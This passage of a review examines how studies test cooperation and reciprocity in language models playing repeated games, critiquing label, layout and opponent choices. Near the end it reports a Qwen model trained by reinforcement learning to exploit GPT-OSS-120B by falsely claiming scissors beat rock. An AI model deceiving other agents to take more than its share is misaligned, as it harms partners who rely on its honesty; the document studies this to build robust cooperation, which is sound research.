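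The model may have combined several cues, following a familiar word if the labels included one. With unfamiliar words, it might have used the numbers in the labels, the order of the rows and the order of the columns. If two of these three cues were enough to decide its move, it would switch moves only in the fully reversed table, as it did. This explanation comes after the fact and rests on very few tests, so it may well be wrong. But a model that chose by the payoffs alone would have defected in all six tests.

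### Four other games

The researchers then replaced the payoff table with tables from four other games, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In Defective Coordination, both players do best if both choose the move labelled "defect".

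Each pair in the next table lists the model's points first. The last two columns give the average joint points when the model cooperates and when it defects, assuming the random opponent makes each move half the time.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only the model defects | Both defect | Joint points, cooperating | Joint points, defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 5 | 3 |
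| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defective Coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 1 | 4 |

The joint-points model almost always cooperated, in every game and whatever the opponent had just done. In Stag Hunt and Chicken, this was also the best way to raise the joint total against a random opponent. In Bach or Stravinsky, the choice of action made no difference to the joint total on average. Defective Coordination is therefore the only one of the four new games that distinguishes a model that maximises joint points from one that always chooses action3. In that game, the model's near-constant cooperation lowered the joint total by an average of 3 points per round.

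Tennant and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model had trained only on a game in which mutual cooperation gives the highest joint total, so it may have learned a bias towards cooperating instead of the goal behind it. Or it may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account. The second explanation doesn't account for the result in Defective Coordination. A random opponent's last move carries no information about its next one, and choosing action4 would have been better there regardless of the history.

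"Unconditional cooperation" may also be too generous a description. The researchers labelled action3 "cooperate" in every game, but two players who wanted to help each other in Defective Coordination would both choose action4. A model that had worked out which action was helpful would have switched to action4 in that game. Together with the swap test, this suggests that the model habitually chooses the lower-numbered or first-listed action.

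The paper measures performance by "moral regret", the gap between the highest moral reward available and the reward the model received. When regret is calculated on the players' joint points, all the trained models did better in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the other three games. A player that ignored the payoffs and always chose action3 against a random opponent would produce the same ranking, averaging 90% of the highest possible joint total in Chicken, 83% in the prisoner's dilemma, 69% in Stag Hunt, 50% in Bach or Stravinsky and 12.5% in Defective Coordination.

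The penalty-trained model had very little regret on its own measure in any of the games. In their conference slides, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) conclude that policies based on a norm generalise to other games better than policies based on consequences. The comparison is uneven because a model can follow the norm, which is never to defect against a player who has just cooperated, without using the payoffs. It can always choose action3 or copy the other player's last action label. To keep its regret on joint points low in every game, a model would have to adjust its choices when the payoffs changed. Even the joint-points model did about as well on the norm as the penalty-trained model.

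### Reworded games and prompts without payoffs

Tennant and colleagues tested three rewordings of the prisoner's dilemma, again using the labels action3 and action4. One replaced the table with four sentences giving the payoffs and called the other player a friend. The models' choices were very similar to those they made with the table. Moving from a table to sentences therefore didn't disrupt the trained behaviour, although Aissi and colleagues found that format changes did disrupt performance on household tasks.

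Another rewording described two people sharing a flat. Action3 meant cleaning it and action4 meant waiting for the flatmate to do so, with the consequences given in words rather than points. The last rewording named the prisoner's dilemma, with an instruction to assume the traditional payoffs. In both cases the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned in the direction of their training, towards defection for the model trained on its own points and towards cooperation for the penalty-trained and joint-points models.

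The prompt that names the game never states which of the two actions means cooperating. A model can lean towards action3 there only because of the label, so the result is not evidence of cooperation. The flat-sharing prompt explains both actions, so the lean towards action3 might reflect some understanding of the situation. But action3 is again the cooperative choice, so a preference for the lower number would have the same effect.

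There is no good baseline for these comparisons. Before fine-tuning, the model mostly failed to give a permitted answer to the structured prompt. Describing the model in the prompt as a moral person who reciprocates kindness, or as one who maximises everyone's payoff, didn't help. It gave permitted answers more readily to the flat-sharing prompt. The study therefore can't separate how far training changed the model's choice of move in the training format from how far it taught the model to answer with a label at all.

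Three other prompts contained no payoffs. The shortest contained only an instruction to choose an action. A longer one added that the model was playing a game with another agent, and the longest also included the other agent's previous action. In the paper's main text, these prompts are described as using the training labels, but the versions in the appendix use action3 and action4.

When told only to choose an action, the penalty-trained and joint-points models mostly gave some answer other than the two labels. When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the trained models answered with one of the labels more than 80% of the time, and the penalty-trained model was very likely to choose the lower-numbered one. Tennant and colleagues consider whether the trained values may have carried over to anything described as a game, or whether the model may have learned to choose the lower-numbered label.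 The second explanation is more plausible here because, without payoffs, neither action is more cooperative than the other.

The prompt that reported the other agent's last action allowed a rough test of reciprocity. A model that reciprocated, or copied, would answer both action3 and action4 with the same action more often than chance. The paper lists the penalty-trained and joint-points models among those that did this for action3, and the own-points and points-plus-penalty models among those that did it for action4. No model appears in both lists, which is what we would expect if each listed model favoured one label whatever the other agent did.

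### Whether the penalty-trained model reciprocates

The best evidence for reciprocity comes from the penalty-trained model's play against the random opponent. According to the main text, the model mostly defected after the opponent defected and almost never did so after the opponent cooperated.

Persistence can't explain that difference, because a random opponent's moves don't depend on the model's. A fixed preference for one label would produce no difference. The result also doesn't fit grim trigger or win-stay-lose-shift, which both defect after a round in which only they defected. A model that defects after most defections will often be the only defector in a round against a random opponent, but this model hardly ever defected after its opponent had cooperated.

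This leaves copying and reciprocating as possible explanations, and the study has no test that separates them. Every game prompt that reports a previous round gives the model's own move first and the other player's second, including the prompt with payoffs in sentences and the flat-sharing story. A model could therefore appear to reciprocate in all of these prompts by copying the second action word it reads about the previous round. A simple test would have been to put the other player's move first.

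Some results don't fit either rule. Swapping the labels made the models with the more cooperative rewards look worse, although neither copying nor reciprocating depends on which word means cooperate. Results from the prompts without payoffs also suggest a preference for the lower-numbered label. And the penalty-trained model came to prefer cooperation in general during training, which is hard to reconcile with its mostly defecting in the tests after the other player defected. Most likely, the model responds to the other player's last move but also favours one label.

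The points-plus-penalty model, whose reward favoured tit-for-tat, gives only limited support for generalisation. In training, it played much as tit-for-tat would. In the tests, a true tit-for-tat player would have had no regret on the norm, but this model had more than the penalty-trained model.

### One small model with a one-round memory

Tennant and colleagues chose a very small model because many systems that run on individual devices will probably use models of this size. Another model might learn a different rule from similar training. Weak evidence for this comes from an unreviewed model card (the description published with a model) on the website of FriendliAI, a company that hosts AI models. It reports training against a tit-for-tat opponent, with a reward based on game points plus a penalty for defecting against a cooperator, and payoffs that varied between episodes. The two-billion-parameter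 Gemma 2 ended up with exactly the response profile of tit-for-tat. With the same settings, Mistral-7B cooperated at least 94% of the time after every outcome, which gives a reciprocity of −0.03. This was a single evaluation, but the Mistral result is a reason not to assume that a reward produces the same rule in every model.

Because the prompt includes only one round of history, the model can't tell whether an opponent has defected once or ten times in a row. The study therefore can't test whether the model would treat a single defection differently from repeated defection. A longer history would also make copying harder, because the model would have to find the right action word among many.

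A random opponent makes the test results easier to interpret, but it never rewards cooperation or punishes defection. The tests therefore don't show whether the trained models could sustain cooperation with a new partner who responds to them, or restore it after a defection.

All the structured game prompts include the question of which action would achieve the highest possible score in points. Only the own-points reward trained the model to pursue that goal alone. Models trained with the other rewards had to learn to act against a literal reading of the question, at least in some rounds. The flat-sharing story and the prompts without payoffs omit the question, so any difference in behaviour there could come from its absence as well as from the new setting.

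In their slides, Tennant and colleagues suggest training on a more diverse set of prompts and games. Variety may not be enough if the games are the wrong kind. *Pedagogical Games*, a later study of moral fine-tuning, reports that training on repeated public goods games transferred to unrelated environments, but training on two-player reciprocity games did not.

An easy remedy for the label problem is to randomise which word means cooperate in each training episode. Under the joint-points reward, a model that always chose action1 would then defect half the time. Each defection would lower its reward by 2 points, so it would earn on average 1 point less per round than a model that identified and chose the cooperative action.

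## Changing how the prompt and the history are laid out

Randomising the action labels in training would leave the layout of the prompt fixed, so a model could still learn a habit tied to that layout. An experimenter can vary the layout without changing what happened in the game by showing the rounds as a table or as sentences, listing either player first, and including or omitting summary statistics.

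A strategy in the repeated game gives a probability of cooperating for each record of past moves. Layout isn't part of that record, so any strategy, from tit-for-tat to always defect, should give the same probabilities in every layout. If a model's answers change with the layout, something other than past moves is affecting them. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence, because a model that always cooperates would pass the test too.

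### One history in four formats

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested four commercial models on a ten-round prisoner's dilemma without fine-tuning them for cooperation. Each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player 0.

Suppose the model cooperated in the first round and its opponent defected. The table format shows the round like this:

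```
Round | You | Opponent | Your payoff | Opp payoff
1 | Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5
```

The narrative format puts the same facts into sentences:

```
In round 1, you chose Cooperate and the opponent chose Defect.
You received 0 points and the opponent received 5.
```

The researchers used each format with and without summary statistics, which made four versions. The statistics were each player's cooperation rate and points, and how often the players had made each combination of moves. A model could work all of this out from the rounds.

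Each model played thirty games per format against a copy of itself. The table shows how its cooperation rate changed, in percentage points, compared with the plain-table format.

| Model | Sentences | Table with statistics | Sentences with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −6.2 | −1.3 | −4.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +2.7 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +9.0 | +10.7 | +13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

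Only the differences for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Gemini's were larger, but its results varied so much between games that thirty games per format were too few to show whether the differences were real. If they are, the sentence format makes GPT-5.2 less cooperative and Gemini more cooperative, so no single correction for layout would work for both models.

These effects are fairly small. But all four formats give the model's own move before the opponent's, as Tennant and colleagues' prompts did, so the results don't show whether the model is reciprocating or copying.

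The other gap is that the researchers measured cooperation rates but not response profiles. Against a random opponent, a player using tit-for-tat and a player tossing a coin both cooperate about half the time, so a format that switched a model from tit-for-tat to random choices would leave its cooperation rate unchanged.

### Effects that self-play can hide

Ye and colleagues found much larger effects when they changed the format of the persona, a short description of the player at the top of the prompt. The persona described a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. They wrote it as prose, a bulleted list and a table.

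Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose version and 23.0% with the bulleted version. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation fell by a similar amount, Gemini's fell by about half as much, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. The wording also differed slightly, so the effect may not come from the bullets alone. For example, the bulleted version has a separate item telling the player to stay strategic and competitive, while the prose version mentions competitiveness only at the end of a longer sentence.

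Replacing the prose with a table had almost no effect on GPT-5.2 in self-play, where cooperation fell by 1.2 points. The researchers also tested the models against four scripted opponents: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and a random player. Against these opponents, the same replacement changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 58.9 points, counting increases and decreases alike. No single change can exceed 100 points, so the format must have affected play against at least three of the four.

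Part of the gap between 1.2 and 58.9 may come from the prompts, which described the opponent as another model in self-play and as a fixed policy in the scripted games. But self-play is also a poor test of layout effects in a cooperative model, including one fine-tuned to cooperate, because when both copies keep cooperating, researchers can't see how the layout affects the response to a defection.

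History format mattered more against scripted opponents for Claude Haiku 4.5 too. Adding statistics to the sentences changed its cooperation rate by 11.4 points on average, compared with 2.3 in self-play. The averages for scripted opponents are somewhat inflated, because chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out.

### Payoffs should matter and names should not

A player who understands the game should respond when the payoffs change and play as before when only the names of the moves change. An experimenter needs both tests, because a model that ignores the prompt will pass the test with new names, and a model that reacts to any change may seem to pass the test with new payoffs.

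In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) started from a sixteen-round prisoner's dilemma and changed the move names and the payoffs, first separately and then together. They took both the new names and the new payoffs from Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The numbers in the table are the points that "you" receive.

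| Version | Names | Both cooperate | Only the other defects | Only you defect | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cooperate, defect | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| New names | Stag, hare | 4 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| New payoffs | Cooperate, defect | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Both new | Stag, hare | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

With the new payoffs, a player does best in a single round by making the same move as the other player, so defecting is no longer always the better move.

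The appendix almost certainly swaps the scores for the game with new names only and the version with both changes. It lists 96 points per player for many pairs of models in the game with new names only, but two players who cooperate for all sixteen rounds get 4 points each per round, or 64 in total, and no pair can average more than that. In the version with both changes, mutual cooperation would earn 96, but most of the listed scores are 64 or less. The next table corrects the swap and gives the average points for four of the models against copies of themselves, using the simplest prompt. None of these models was fine-tuned for cooperation.

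| Model | Original | New names | New payoffs | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 32 | 33 | 68 | 96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 33 | 44 | 47 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 53 | 66 | 96 |
| *Both players always cooperate* | *64* | *64* | *96* | *96* |
| *Both players always defect* | *32* | *32* | *32* | *32* |

Georgousis and colleagues take the 96 points that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned under the new payoffs as a sign of real sensitivity to incentives. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cooperated in every round of the original game, so it would also have scored 96 if it had ignored the new payoffs and kept cooperating.

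Claude Sonnet 4's results are better evidence. It always defected in the original game, almost always defected when only the names changed, and cooperated much more when the payoffs changed. Mistral Large came closest to full cooperation when the names matched the payoffs, which could mean that it partly relies on recognising a familiar game. However, each figure comes from only five games, and some averages hide large differences between games.

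The scripted opponents are of little use for testing cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because none of them rewards it. The script called tit-for-tat always defects in this game, because it makes the best single-round reply to the model's last move. With Stag Hunt payoffs, the best reply is to match that move, so changing the payoffs also changed the script from always defecting to copying the model.

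The researchers made similar changes to rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, the safest strategy is to choose each move a third of the time. When they tripled the points for paper against rock, the safest strategy became 60% scissors and 20% each for rock and paper. Many models still played each move close to a third of the time. Playing equal thirds in this version loses an average of two thirds of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. The researchers also swapped the names of the moves, which leaves equal thirds as the safest strategy. This caused less trouble, although Mistral Large and DeepSeek R1 became less consistent.

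Names can also override payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tested GPT-4.1, again without fine-tuning it for cooperation. One condition was a single-round game that exchanged the moves' labels, putting the word "defect" on the move that earns less whatever the other player does. Without a persona, GPT-4.1 chose that move. A model that has memorised "defect" as the textbook answer would do the same, much as the small model fine-tuned by Tennant and colleagues kept choosing the word from its training after a swap.

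### One sentence can change the strategy

Neutral labels avoid such associations, but they don't make a prompt neutral. Pal and colleagues called the moves L and R and left out the usual language of the game. The five models they tested, none fine-tuned for cooperation, still played very differently from one another. The table gives the response profiles of four of them and the three contrasts calculated from each.

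| Model | p_CC | p_CD | p_DC | p_DD | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |

GPT-5, the fifth model, played much like Claude Sonnet 4 but cooperated only 27 times out of 50 after a round in which it alone had defected.

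The original prompt told the models that the interaction would last several rounds. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced that line with the probability that the game would end after each round. Llama then played grim trigger at every probability they tried, even 1%. Its reciprocity changed little, from 0.58 to 0.50, but its persistence rose from −0.14 to 0.50. Under the original prompt, it almost always returned to cooperation after exploiting a cooperative partner, but with the new line it never did. The new line adds information, but a 1% chance of stopping gives little reason to become less forgiving. Claude Sonnet 4 kept its original strategy at every probability.

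The researchers also added single sentences to the original prompt, four of them meant to make the models more competitive. When told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five models reasonably switched to always defecting, except that GPT-5 and Llama did not defect consistently in the opening round.

The response to "Maximize your own number of points" is harder to justify. The original prompt already defined the final reward as the total points over all rounds. Yet adding this sentence made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect almost always, which earns less than cooperating against a tit-for-tat partner in a long game. GPT-5 and Llama continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation.

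This matters when comparing studies, because their prompts differ in this way. Tennant and colleagues asked which action would achieve the highest score, and Georgousis and colleagues told their models to maximise their points. If a fine-tuned model cooperates under one of these prompts and defects under the other, the cause may be a sentence in the prompt that would have had the same effect before training.

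Nakajima found another very large effect by comparing prompts that differed in one passage at a time. He picked out the passage whose replacement changed GPT-4.1's behaviour most and confirmed the effect in new games. Rewording that passage and moving it elsewhere in the prompt raised cooperation from 0 to 37 out of 40 choices. Because he changed the wording and the position together, the result doesn't show which mattered.

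By contrast, raising the probability of another round from 10% to 90% should matter to a strategic player. Across sixteen prompts with different personas, it raised first-round cooperation by only about 8 percentage points. The uncertainty is large (from a fall of about 17 points to a rise of 33), and these prompts differ from the one without a persona. The study is also a preprint by a single author at an investment firm, and it mainly tests one model.

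### Keeping the most consistent prompt

Researchers often try several prompts in a pilot and keep the one that gives the most consistent answers. Tennant and colleagues chose their action labels partly because they gave consistent answers. This makes sense for a training prompt, since a model that keeps giving invalid answers is hard to train. But choosing a test prompt this way removes the variation that the test should measure.

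Reporting only the layout with the highest score can overstate a model's reciprocity even when layout makes no difference. Suppose the true reciprocity is 0.30 in each of five layouts. With fifty answers per outcome, each measurement has a standard error of up to 0.07. With an error of 0.07, the highest of the five measurements will average about 0.38, which is too high by about a quarter.

When layout does matter, the error can be much larger. A model that plays tit-for-tat in one layout and answers at random in the other four has an average reciprocity of 0.2, but a researcher who keeps only the layout where the model plays most consistently will report 1.

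Reporting only the average over prompts also hides variation. In Nakajima's repeated games, the average cooperation rate over the sixteen personas was between 35% and 51%, depending on the condition. Three of the four averages fell within the range he had set in advance as a plausible match for human players. But the eight personas with more cooperative traits had cooperation rates 51 to 72 percentage points higher than the other eight.

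A better practice is to use the pilot only to choose the training prompt, then test the trained model on every layout from the pilot, including the rejected ones, and report each layout's results separately. Ye and colleagues also recommend deciding before the test how large a change would count against the claim. For a claim about reciprocity, a researcher might require a score of at least 0.5 in every layout.

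### Comparing the same model before and after training

None of these four groups fine-tuned a model for cooperation, so their results serve as baselines. As with payoff size, if a fine-tuned model behaves differently under two layouts, it may have done so before training.

The remedy is to measure reciprocity in every layout before and after training and compare the gains. The numbers in this table are invented. In the training layout, the prompt shows the history as a table with the model's own move first.

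| Layout | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table, own move first (training layout) | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| Sentences, own move first | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Sentences with statistics, own move first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Table, other player's move first | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

Reciprocity is 0.5 after training in both versions with sentences, but training improved it only in the one without statistics. Someone who looked only at the trained model would conclude that training had carried over equally well to both.

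In the last row, training has made things worse. A model that had learned to copy the second move in each row of the table would now copy its own last move, so its reciprocity would fall towards 0 and its persistence rise towards 1. If persistence didn't rise, the new order might instead have confused the model.

A basic version of the experiment needs four layouts: a table or sentences, each with either player listed first. For each layout, the experimenter presents each of the four possible previous rounds under both assignments of the action labels, which makes 32 prompts. Sampling 50 answers to each prompt gives 1,600 answers before training and 1,600 after. Most answers are a single word, so this takes little compute.

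Fifty answers per prompt would reveal only large differences, however. For one label assignment, the margin of error on the difference between two layouts' gains is up to ±0.28. Reducing it to ±0.10 takes about 384 answers per prompt. With an open model, the experimenter can avoid sampling error by reading the probabilities of the two action words from the model's output.

The comparison also needs a second trained model as a control. The small model that Tennant and colleagues used mostly failed to give a permitted answer before training, so part of any gain could come from learning the answer format. The control would train on the same prompts for the same length of time, but it would be rewarded for giving either permitted word. If its reciprocity rose as much as the cooperation-trained model's, the reward for cooperation would not explain the gain.

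## Testing against opponents absent from training

A model whose moves stay the same in every layout may still have learned a rule that works only with its training partner. The easiest way to test a trained model is to have it play a copy of itself, but self-play can't distinguish tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. With the payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 points used at the start, either strategy earns 30 points in ten rounds against its own copy.

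Unconditional cooperation and tit-for-tat produce different moves only after the opponent defects. Over ten rounds against a player who always defects, an unconditional cooperator scores 0 points, while a tit-for-tat player scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine.

### Five kinds of test opponent

A defector alone is not enough, because tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond to it in the same way. A useful set has at least five members:

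- A cooperator, which always cooperates.
- A defector, which always defects.
- A reciprocator, such as tit-for-tat.
- A switcher, which changes strategy midway. The one in the table below defects in rounds one to five and then cooperates.
- An exploiter, which looks for players who don't retaliate. This one cooperates in rounds one and three and defects in round two. If the tested player defects in round three, the exploiter cooperates for the rest of the game. Otherwise it defects from round four on.

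The table shows how many times in ten rounds each strategy cooperates with each opponent.

| Tested strategy | Cooperator | Defector | Reciprocator | Switcher | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Grim trigger | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 10 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

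The cooperator and the reciprocator don't distinguish between the first four strategies, but they test for other failures. Play against the cooperator would show whether a model exploits harmless partners, and play against the reciprocator would show whether it can sustain cooperation with a responsive partner. The switcher distinguishes tit-for-tat from grim trigger, since only tit-for-tat forgives. A second switcher that starts by cooperating would show whether a model still retaliates after several rounds of cooperation.

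Points are a poor measure against the switcher, because it follows a script that ignores the other player and so can't punish defection. Tit-for-tat earns 20 points against it, grim trigger 24 and always defect 25. Points are more informative against the exploiter, where an unconditional cooperator earns 6 and tit-for-tat earns 28.

An opponent is held-out only if the model didn't train with it, so for a model trained against tit-for-tat, the reciprocator column measures training performance. Playing against any of these opponents also can't show whether the model is reciprocating or just copying the word at a fixed place in the prompt, so the layout tests are still necessary.

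### How models treat a new partner without cooperation training

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline from models that were not fine-tuned for cooperation. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, prompting each to maximise its own total points. In single-round games, all of them defected nearly every time except GPT-4o, the oldest, which cooperated about half the time in most games.

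The researchers then had the models play the games over multiple rounds, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. The prompt showed the last three rounds. In one version, each model kept the same partner. In the others, it met a randomly chosen partner every round and saw that partner's recent record with other players. One of these versions also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of their partners.

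In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each cooperative move therefore adds one point to the pair's total, and the share of cooperative moves equals the average score per player per round minus 1.

| Condition | Average points | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1.10 | 10% |
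| Same partner every round | 1.77 | 77% |
| New partner every round, with that partner's record | 1.41 | 41% |
| New partner every round, with the longer chain of records | 1.36 | 36% |

Cooperation fell by roughly half when partners changed, and the drop persisted when Tewolde and colleagues varied the length of the history and the chance of another round. Across these settings, average scores stayed between 1.77 and 1.86 with a fixed partner and between 1.32 and 1.54 with changing partners.

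With changing partners, the models cooperated less with a stranger who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. When the stranger had just defected, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time. Punishing defectors this way spreads defection, because the punisher then has a defection on its own record and its next partner may punish it. Showing the models a longer chain of records didn't raise cooperation, perhaps because they handled the extra text badly. It should have helped, since a longer chain can show that a defection was a punishment.

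As with payoff size and layout, a researcher who tests a fine-tuned model with strangers needs the original model's results for comparison.

### Reinforcement learning that produces greedy players

Training can also make a model worse with new partners. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models through self-play, rewarding each player for its own points. They used three ten-round games.

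The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player scored 5 points for defecting while the other cooperated. The prompt labelled the moves A and B and did not name the game.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player claims a quantity of each kind. If the claims add up to more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. Both players do best over time if each leaves the items that the other values more.

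The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and communication. Two players divide ten coins. Each receives a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other player. Each sends one message and then claims a number of coins. After the round, both see the hands and the claims, so each can tell whether the other lied.

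If both players are honest and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins, that player earns 100 points and the other nothing. Each player holds the winning hand half the time, so each averages 50 points per round. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5. If one player always claims everything and the other claims coins only with the winning hand, the first averages 52.5 points and the second 25.

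Trust-and-Split therefore has the payoff structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each round, greed gains a player 2.5 points and lowers the partner's score by 25. By the calculation used earlier for tit-for-tat, if the partner answers each greedy round with one of its own, greed reduces the player's expected total score whenever the chance of another round exceeds 10%.

All the models nevertheless became greedy in all three games. Tennant and colleagues' model also learned to defect when trained on its own points, but its reward counted only the current round. Here each move also received credit for points in later rounds, so short-term rewards can't fully explain the greed. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. If that player doesn't yet punish greed, greedy moves earn more points, and training doesn't push either copy to start reciprocating.

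Greedy training could also produce a model that exploits larger ones. Piche and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to earn points against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They left GPT-OSS-120B unchanged and ran it with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model began to take more than its share. In some rounds it said that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and claimed fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result.

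### How Advantage Alignment works

To train models that cooperate without being easy to exploit, the researchers adapted Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that three of them had helped design for small neural networks. The algorithm credits a move partly for its effect on what the other player will learn.

1. The two players play a batch of games. For each round, the program adds up the points each player earns from then on, giving less weight to later rounds.
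2. It subtracts the average of the same quantity in comparable games. The result is the player's advantage in that round, which is positive if things went better than usual.
3. It adds up the trained player's own advantages in earlier rounds, giving less weight to older ones. A positive sum means that the game has gone well for that player so far.
4. It multiplies this sum by the other player's advantage in the current round.
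5. It adds a scaled version of the product to the trained player's own current advantage. Training makes the move more likely if the total is positive and less likely if it is negative.

With *A* for the trained player's advantage and *B* for the other player's, the credit for a move in round *t* is

credit = *A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ(γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …).

In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues set β, the strength of the added term, to 0.5 and the discount γ to 0.9. Suppose that cooperating now gives the trained player an advantage of −0.5 and the other player one of +2. If the trained player's advantage was +1 in each of the two previous rounds, the sum in brackets is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.71, or about 1.54, so the credit is 1.04 and cooperation becomes more likely. If the two earlier advantages were each −1, the credit is −2.04 and cooperation becomes less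 likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning would use −0.5 in both cases and discourage cooperation.

The formula is derived from the assumption that the other player chooses a move more often the higher its reward. If the trained player returns a favour, the other player's earlier helpful move earns a high reward, and the other player will repeat it. If the trained player punishes a harmful move, that move earns less.

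The calculation requires both players' rewards during training. After training, the model plays from its own prompt, like any other model. It played half of its training games against earlier versions of itself to vary its opponents.

### Scores against each opponent

Piche and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight random seeds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with themselves and with a script that always cooperates. Against a constant defector they lost only the first round, as tit-for-tat does. This result alone is little evidence of what the training achieved, because the original Qwen model also played much like tit-for-tat when prompted to. The same kind of prompt did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

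The next table gives average points per round in those games. In Split No-Comm, the cooperator and the greedy player are scripts. In Trust-and-Split, where players have to write messages, both are language models. The cooperator was trained on the players' joint points and the greedy player on its own points.

| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
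| Advantage Alignment agent, cooperator | 134.0, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent, greedy player | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Cooperator, greedy player | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against greedy players, the Advantage Alignment agents earned almost as much as a greedy player would have, and far more than the cooperators did. They also earned much more with each other than two greedy players do. Copying a word from the prompt could explain tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is unlikely to explain these results, because the right claim in each round depends on who values the items more.

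On average, the agents seem to exploit cooperators, but the averages include seeds that ended in greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds did. If those two scored exactly what the greedy player scores against a cooperator, the other six averaged about 43 points to the cooperators' 44, so those six did not exploit cooperators. In Split No-Comm, where two seeds also ended in greedy play, the same correction still leaves the remaining agents ahead by about 131 to 114.

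The most demanding test used an exploiter that learns. A scripted exploiter tries one strategy, whereas a model trained to earn points against a fixed opponent can search for any weakness. The researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new models against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. These models learned to cooperate, although models trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B had learned to exploit it. A stronger model or longer training might still find a weakness.

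None of the opponents used for scoring changed strategy during a game. The evidence for forgiveness is a few example games, including one in Trust-and-Split where an agent turned greedy in round seven after its partner did, then cooperated again in round nine after its partner had resumed cooperating. Players kept the same partner throughout, so the study can't show how the agents would treat a new partner whose past behaviour they knew.

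It is also unclear how well the method works on models other than Qwen 2.5. All three attempts to train Olmo 3 7B with the same settings failed because the model's output became malformed. The researchers note that behaviour could depend on the answer format they requested, and they settled on one that worked.

### Playing well without predicting the opponent

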